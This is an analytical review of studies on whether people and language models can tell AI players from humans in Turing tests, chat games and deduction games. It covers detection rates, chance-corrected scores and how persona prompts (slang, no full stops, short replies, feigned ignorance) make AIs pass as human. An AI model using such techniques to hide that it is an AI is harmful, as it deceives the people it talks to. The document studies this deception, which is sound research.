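Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to language models, in what is known as an inverted Turing test. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%. GPT-4 labelled only 35% of the real people as human, but 71% of the chats by the most convincing GPT-4 witness. Its accuracy was higher, at 58%, on a sample of 50 transcripts that it read in sequence and for which it could see its earlier verdicts. The students' overall accuracy was 48.6%. The researchers say GPT-4's 58% matches the students' accuracy, but the figure they cite, 58.2%, is how often the students recognised real people.

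Students and models gave similar reasons for their verdicts. When they called a witness human, they most often cited plausible answers and an informal tone. Yet the students and GPT-4 agreed on only 56% of verdicts, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Either they saw informality in different chats, or the reasons they gave didn't determine their verdicts. Both possibilities are reasons not to treat players' explanations as a measure of which cues they use.

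Newer models are much better at telling humans from AI in chat transcripts. Hager and colleagues asked language models to pick the human in each of their 557 pairs of chats from the three-party Turing test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for human judges.

The human figure in that comparison appears to come from the people who conducted the original chats, not from a new group of readers, so it can't show whether people find reading chats harder than asking questions. The comparison does show that the text contained evidence the live judges missed or misread. Hager and colleagues point out that the models came out after the AI witnesses and may have been trained on such systems' output. Their training data may even have included these chats, since Jones and Bergen had already released their data.

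The models' advantage may not extend beyond text. In *Human or Machine?*, nine models that judged spoken dialogues averaged 45% accuracy, while human judges reached 73%. Several models labelled most dialogues as conversations between two people.

### Why a cue stops working

A persona prompt can remove the cues that judges rely on. Opus 4.6 identified the human in 95.8% of transcript pairs in which the AI had no persona, but in only 59.0% of pairs in which it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6%, and the human judges fell from 68.5% to 39.9%, well below chance. ELIZA accounts for little of the models' decline. Both models recognised it every time, but without the ELIZA pairs, Opus would still have scored about 95% and GPT-5.5 about 92% on the AIs that had no persona.

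The prompt, which Hager and colleagues reprint, contains specific instructions rather than a general request to sound young. The model must never end a sentence with a full stop, must leave out apostrophes and must keep most responses under five words. It should use slang such as "fr" ("for real") and "ngl" ("not gonna lie"), but not constantly. It should not have, or pretend to have, wide knowledge of the world. Most of these instructions remove a habit that people associate with chatbots.

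Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of human witnesses use slang but only 10% of AIs do. A judge sees one of each, picks whichever uses slang as the human, and guesses if both do or neither does. Only the human uses slang in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs. In another 42%, the judge has to guess and is right half the time. She is therefore right in 54% + 21% = 75% of games.

Now a prompt raises the AIs' use of slang to 90%, while people write as before. Only the human uses slang in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of pairs, and the witnesses are alike in 58%. The judge's detection rate is 6% + 58%/2 = 35%. Slang still separates the groups, but it now indicates the AI, so a judge who reversed her rule would be right 65% of the time. She would only know to reverse it if someone told her the answers or she noticed that the slang was overdone.

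In a sample pair from the paper, one witness talks about hiking trails and fast food. The other says "yeah me too fr" and "haven't heard of him ngl", using both of the prompt's examples of slang. The sample doesn't show which witness is the AI. Anyone who had read the prompt would suspect the second, but a judge who expects an AI to be formal might well choose that witness as the human.

This reversal may also explain why vocabulary alone was useless on the full set. If formal words marked the AIs without a persona and slang marked the AIs with one, a single list of suspicious words would fail. A classifier that used only witnesses' word frequencies was 47% accurate. A small language model trained on the same task reached 78% on chats it had not seen in training, so the chats did contain patterns that a program could learn.

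GPTZero, the commercial detector that scored 89% on these pairs, instead estimates how predictable the text is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the AI had a persona. It did worst on ELIZA, at 59%, presumably because a rule-based program doesn't choose words the way a language model does. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

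Prompting can also make an AI's predictability harder to detect. In the older transcripts, Rathi and colleagues tried a simple detector based on how likely each word was. It was 62% accurate overall but only 47% accurate on the most convincing GPT-4 witness, whose messages were about as predictable as a person's. Human players can't calculate word probabilities during a game, so this cue would be of little use in Mafia even if it always worked.

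Prompts don't always remove a cue completely. Both Mafia models wrote longer messages than the humans despite instructions to be brief. Trying to give an AI human habits can also create a new cue, as when the AI made by Wellyanto and colleagues overused the emojis and slang of the person it was imitating.

An AI player's lack of knowledge about its surroundings is harder to fix with instructions about style, but designers can supply some details in advance. The three-party test's prompt includes a location, the current time, recent news and the top songs in the charts, along with an instruction to make an educated guess about the weather. It also describes the colours of the chat window, so asking about them would no longer help identify the AI.

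Publishing a list of the cues that work could make them stop working sooner, because developers can instruct an AI to avoid each one. Hager and colleagues analysed their judges' errors in more detail but decided not to publish the results. They worried that people would tune systems to the exploitable cues in the benchmark instead of making them better at telling humans from AIs.

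## Why detection rates differ so much

Detection scores, corrected for chance, range from 0.67 in DoppelBot to −0.46 in the Turing test with GPT-4.5. No single feature of the studies explains that order. The best-supported explanation is the AI's prompt, because Jones and Bergen varied it at random within one experiment. Most of the other explanations rest on comparisons between studies that differ in several ways at once.

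### The cases on one scale

The table includes a study of ordinary teamwork, *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). People worked in teams with AI members that posed as human, and classified each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They recognised 30.8% of the AI teammates, but mistook 27.6% of the human teammates for AIs. If "not sure" counts as half right, about 52% of their answers were correct. They made roughly 850 judgements of AIs and as many of humans, estimated from the widths of the published confidence intervals.

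Where judges labelled participants one by one, the detection rate below is the average of their accuracy on AIs and their accuracy on humans, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Game and AI | Did players know of an AI? | Task | Detection rate | Chance level | Score | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoppelBot day 2, gpt-4o-mini | Yes | Vote for any of three AIs | 86.7% | 60% | 0.67 | 215 votes over both days |
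| Mafia, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Pick the one AI | 59.6% | 14.6% | 0.53 | 21 games |
| DoppelBot day 1, gpt-4o-mini | Yes | Vote for any of three AIs | 79.3% | 60% | 0.48 | As for day 2 |
| TuringHotel, four small models | Yes | Label three others | About 70% | 50% | 0.40 | 17 people |
| *Human or Not?*, several models | Yes | Label one partner | 66.5% | 50% | 0.33 | Over 10 million guesses |
| Three-party Turing test, GPT-4.5 without persona | Yes | Choose between two | 64.5% | 50% | 0.29 | 141 games |
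| Mastodon; GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 | Yes | Tick the bots | 57% or 64% | 50% | 0.14 or 0.28 | 36 forms |
| Two-party Turing test, GPT-4 | Yes | Label one partner | 56.5% | 50% | 0.13 | 500 participants |
| Finnish Turing test, GPT-5.2 | Yes | Choose between two | 52% | 50% | 0.03 | 33 clear verdicts |
| *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* | No | Label each teammate | About 52% | 50% | 0.03 | About 1,700 judgements |
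| Mafia, Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Pick the one AI | 14.9% | 15.6% | −0.01 | 12 games |
| Three-party Turing test, GPT-4.5 with persona | Yes | Choose between two | 27.2% | 50% | −0.46 | 254 games |
| Diplomacy 2024, CICERO | Yes | Label each opponent | F-score of 0.81 | Unclear | None | 24 games |
| Diplomacy 2022, CICERO | No | None | None | None | None | 40 games |

CICERO's 2022 league has no score because, as far as is known, nobody asked the players to guess who was an AI. Recording a detection rate of 0% would count their silence as wrong guesses. The Avalon games are missing for a similar reason. Rahimirad and colleagues didn't tell the students that AI agents were playing, and their questionnaires covered how much the Good players contributed and how helpful their comments were. The Personal Imitation Game is missing because the friends had to identify the real author and didn't know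 that an AI was playing.

The Mastodon experiment has two scores because it's unclear whether each student judged all the AI accounts or only half of them.

Several other scores depend on the choice of baseline. In DoppelBot, pupils who recognised only their own copies could have been right about 80% of the time. Against that baseline, the scores would be about 0 for day 1 and 0.35 for day 2. TuringHotel would score 0.68 under the strict marking rule that Di Maio and colleagues describe. *Human or Not?* would score 0.36 if calculated from its overall accuracy of 68%, which is higher because players readily answered "human". A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two rows therefore means very little, but the gap between 0.53 and −0.46 is too large to come from scoring alone.

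### Knowing about the AI and wanting to find it

Knowing that an AI is playing seems to help people find it, which fits the near-zero score for the hidden teammates and the absence of accusations in the 2022 Diplomacy league. But knowing is not enough, because players also knew about the AI in the two lowest-scoring rows of the table.

The teamwork study also shows why it's hard to measure detection without disclosure. When researchers ask "Was this teammate an AI?", people start to suspect somebody. Participants suspected more than a quarter of their human teammates and only a slightly larger share of their AI teammates, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap (24.6% to 30.6% for humans and 27.7% to 33.9% for AIs).

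That might be because nobody was looking for clues during the task, or because the AIs wrote like people. Testing the first explanation would require telling half of the teams about the AI at the start and asking both halves the same questions at the end. None of the studies in the table did this.

The results do not clearly show that players detect AIs better when they have a reason to find them. The pupils in DoppelBot could only win by finding AIs, and they scored well. The Mafia players knew that an AI was present but had a game to win, and they did no better than guessing against the larger model. However, Mafia players with the same distraction scored 0.53 against the smaller model, about the same as the pupils on day 1. In the Turing test, the judges only had to find the machine, and they scored −0.46 against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

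So having the goal of identifying the AI can't make up for misleading cues, and people can sometimes spot a clumsy AI while busy with something else. The goal may still matter when useful cues are present but take some attention to notice. The larger Mafia model's longer messages were probably such a cue. Paying half of the Mafia players a bonus for naming the AI would be a cheap way to test this.

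### Questions, company and time

A player who can question a suspect should have an advantage over someone who only reads the chat. In the one direct comparison, live judges in a two-party Turing test did much better than students who read the transcripts, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

Other results suggest the opposite. The two researchers who read DoppelBot transcripts at their leisure identified the AI more accurately than the pupils who had been in the chat. Readers may also benefit from good questions asked by others. Hager and colleagues warn that Turing test transcripts may contain more useful evidence than ordinary conversations, because the judges were trying to expose the AI.

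There is even less evidence about whether conferring helps. The pupils could share their suspicions and did well, while the judges in the Turing tests worked alone and often did badly, but the two groups also faced different models with different prompts. On *The Circle*, players heard one another's suspicions and most accused the same human. Conferring probably helps when someone has real evidence, for example when a pupil knows that a copy is lying about its name, and does harm when the first confident guess is wrong. To check this, researchers could collect a private guess from each player before and after the discussion.

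More time doesn't have a consistent effect either. TuringHotel's conversations lasted three minutes and people scored 0.40. The students on Mastodon had four days and scored 0.14 or 0.28, though their assigned personas probably made the task harder.

In the Turing tests, judges recruited from the same site scored −0.29 against Llama 3.1 405B with a persona in five-minute games and −0.11 in fifteen-minute games, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors.

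Hager and colleagues also found no simple relationship between conversation length and accuracy in the five-minute tests. Human judges stayed near chance at most lengths. This doesn't rule out a benefit from longer conversations, because the lengths weren't randomly assigned and few conversations were very long. Confused judges may also keep asking questions, which would make long conversations look less helpful than they are.

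### Practice and experience with AI

*Human or Machine?*, the 2026 test with spoken dialogue, gives the clearest sign that experience helps. Its 397 judges made 2,968 judgements of recordings, most of them between 20 seconds and a minute long. Those who described themselves as most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger judges also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference.

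This gap is probably too large to be due to chance unless the groups were very small. Even with 100 judgements in each group, it would be about 2.3 standard errors. The paper's discussion of the gap includes neither the group sizes nor a significance test.

A bigger problem is that about two thirds of the judgements concerned machine-made speech. Of the 2,791 judgements in the paper's breakdown by length, 922 were about two humans talking, 967 about a human talking to an AI, and 902 about dialogues the researchers produced with speech synthesis. Someone who always answered "machine" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than the judges least familiar with AI. Judges more familiar with AI may therefore have done better partly because they were quicker to suspect a machine. That can't explain the whole gap, because always answering "machine" would not have reached 78.8%.

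Familiarity and age are also hard to separate here. If younger people use AI more, the same judges may account for both results.

Text-based tests have produced conflicting results on whether knowledge of language models is linked to accuracy. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. In their later three-party test, with 284 participants, they found no consistent relationship between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use.

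One possible reason is that experience teaches people what an ordinary chatbot sounds like. That would help them spot an AI that writes like one, but could hurt against an AI prompted to be brief, slangy and ignorant. In a test that mixes both, the effects might cancel out. This is only a conjecture, but it could easily be checked by calculating the relationship separately for AIs with and without a persona. Spoken dialogue would be different because the AI's voice also helped people identify it. The speech systems had flat intonation, misplaced stress and little emotion, which a text prompt doesn't easily fix.

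TuringHotel provides almost no evidence on this point. Its 13 participants from computing were 72.8% accurate and its two from the humanities were 50% accurate, but two people are too few to represent the humanities. The entry form also included a question about experience with AI, and comparing those answers would have been more useful.

It is also unclear whether practice within a study improves detection. The DoppelBot pupils did better on their second day, and people who had met CICERO before did better than newcomers, but both results have other possible explanations. In the 2023 Turing test, a correlation between games played and accuracy doesn't show that playing made anyone more accurate, because good judges may have enjoyed the game more and played longer.

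None of these studies taught or gave feedback to a randomly chosen half of the judges and then tested everyone on new conversations. Schumacher and colleagues cite a study by Dugan and colleagues in which people with suitable incentives got better over time at finding the point where a text switched from human to machine writing. That suggests people can learn to detect AI writing, but finding a switch in a document is quite different from identifying a player who replies.

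Testing the effect of feedback in Mafia would take little extra work. Eckhaus and colleagues already reveal the AI after every game, so they could withhold the answer from some groups and compare how well those groups and the others identify the AI in their next game.

### The model and its prompt

Model size seems to explain much of the difference in detection rates in Mafia. Players could identify the model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 70 billion, although the two sets of games also differed in other ways.

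Model size had no clear effect in TuringHotel. But the models ranged only from 7 billion to about 20 billion parameters, and each had its own prompt, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Size doesn't explain the differences between studies either. Judges in the three-party Turing test scored 0.24 against the 405-billion-parameter Llama without a persona, although that model is nearly six times as large as the Llama model that Mafia players couldn't identify.

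General ability isn't a reliable guide to how often an AI is detected. *Human or Machine?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between four speech systems' scores on a reasoning benchmark and how often they passed as human. Four systems are far too few to rule out a relationship, but there is no obvious reason why better reasoning should make an AI sound more like a person, and a system that answers every question correctly may seem less human than one that sounds bored.

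The evidence about prompts is much stronger. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the randomised experiments in which judges met the same model with and without a persona. The persona lowered the judges' scores from positive to negative for both GPT-4.5 and Llama. The format, time limit and pool of judges were the same in each comparison, so they cannot explain the drop.

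Two older tests also suggest that the prompt affects detection rates. GPT-3.5 passed as human in 20% of games in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test and 50% in their 2024 test. ELIZA passed in 22% of games both times, and real people in 66% and 67%, so the judges seem to have been about equally strict. A better prompt is the most likely reason for GPT-3.5's improvement, though OpenAI may also have updated the model between the tests.

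The effect of a persona depends on the other players. The same slang might do little to disguise the AI if everyone has already met that persona, and it could make the AI easier to spot among players who all write in full sentences.

Schumacher and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the live chat, the players' age and the need to defend one's own identity. They recommend a fractional factorial design, in which researchers vary several features at once but run only a planned selection of the possible combinations. For a mixed game, those features could include the prompt, disclosure and a reward for finding the AI. Such a study would need many more than 12 games.

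### How old the models are

Most of the AI players ran on models that are now well out of date. Mafia used Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and DoppelBot used gpt-4o-mini, all released in 2024. TuringHotel used small, freely available models, including two from the Qwen2.5 family and one built on Llama 3.1. The Mastodon experiment is even older. CICERO dates from 2022 and plays only Diplomacy.

The Turing tests are more recent and used GPT-5 in the fifteen-minute games and GPT-5.2 in the Finnish ones. Even these models are behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Hager and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only as judges of old conversations. They note that their benchmark may not show how well anyone would detect more recent models. There appears to be no published detection rate for a mixed deduction game with a current frontier model.

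A newer model may be no harder to find than an older one. It could probably follow a complicated persona more closely, remember what it had said and avoid the repetition that exposed the small Mafia model. But with an ordinary prompt it may still sound like an assistant, as GPT-4.5 did, and its makers may have trained it to admit that it is an AI.

The judges are changing too. *Human or Machine?* suggests that passing may become harder as the public grows more familiar with AI. That prediction is rather speculative because it comes from comparing different people at one time, not from following the same people as they gained experience. The rates for 2024 models could overestimate or underestimate those for today's models, and correcting them in either direction isn't safe without new games.

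### Why one study can't settle it

The three-party Turing test results could be used to argue that people can still identify AI or that they no longer can. Judges identified GPT-4.5 in nearly two thirds of games when it had no persona, but in about a quarter when it had one. The judges came from the same groups and the underlying model was the same.

The Mafia experiment by Eckhaus and colleagues has the same problem, because its result depends on which model played. People found the AI at four times the chance rate in the 21 games with the small model, but did no better than guessing in the 12 games with the large model.

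The claim that people "can no longer tell" also implies a change over time, which can only be shown with comparable tests from different times. ELIZA provides a comparison because the program stays the same. It passed as human in 22% of games in 2023, 22% in 2024 and 23% in the experiments published in 2025, so judges don't appear to have become worse at identifying a simple program. However, the format changed between the last two tests, and no mixed deduction game has a similar control.

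A score near zero doesn't show that people can't identify the AI, because the sample may be small, or correct and mistaken readings of a cue may cancel out. A high score like that of the DoppelBot pupils may not carry over to ordinary games, where players don't have a copy of themselves to find.

Anyone who wants to deceive people with an AI can choose its prompt, so success at detecting a chatbot with an ordinary prompt is weak evidence that people could detect one set up to deceive them. But detection rates for a persona that researchers selected because it fooled people are a poor guide to how often people would detect the average AI account.
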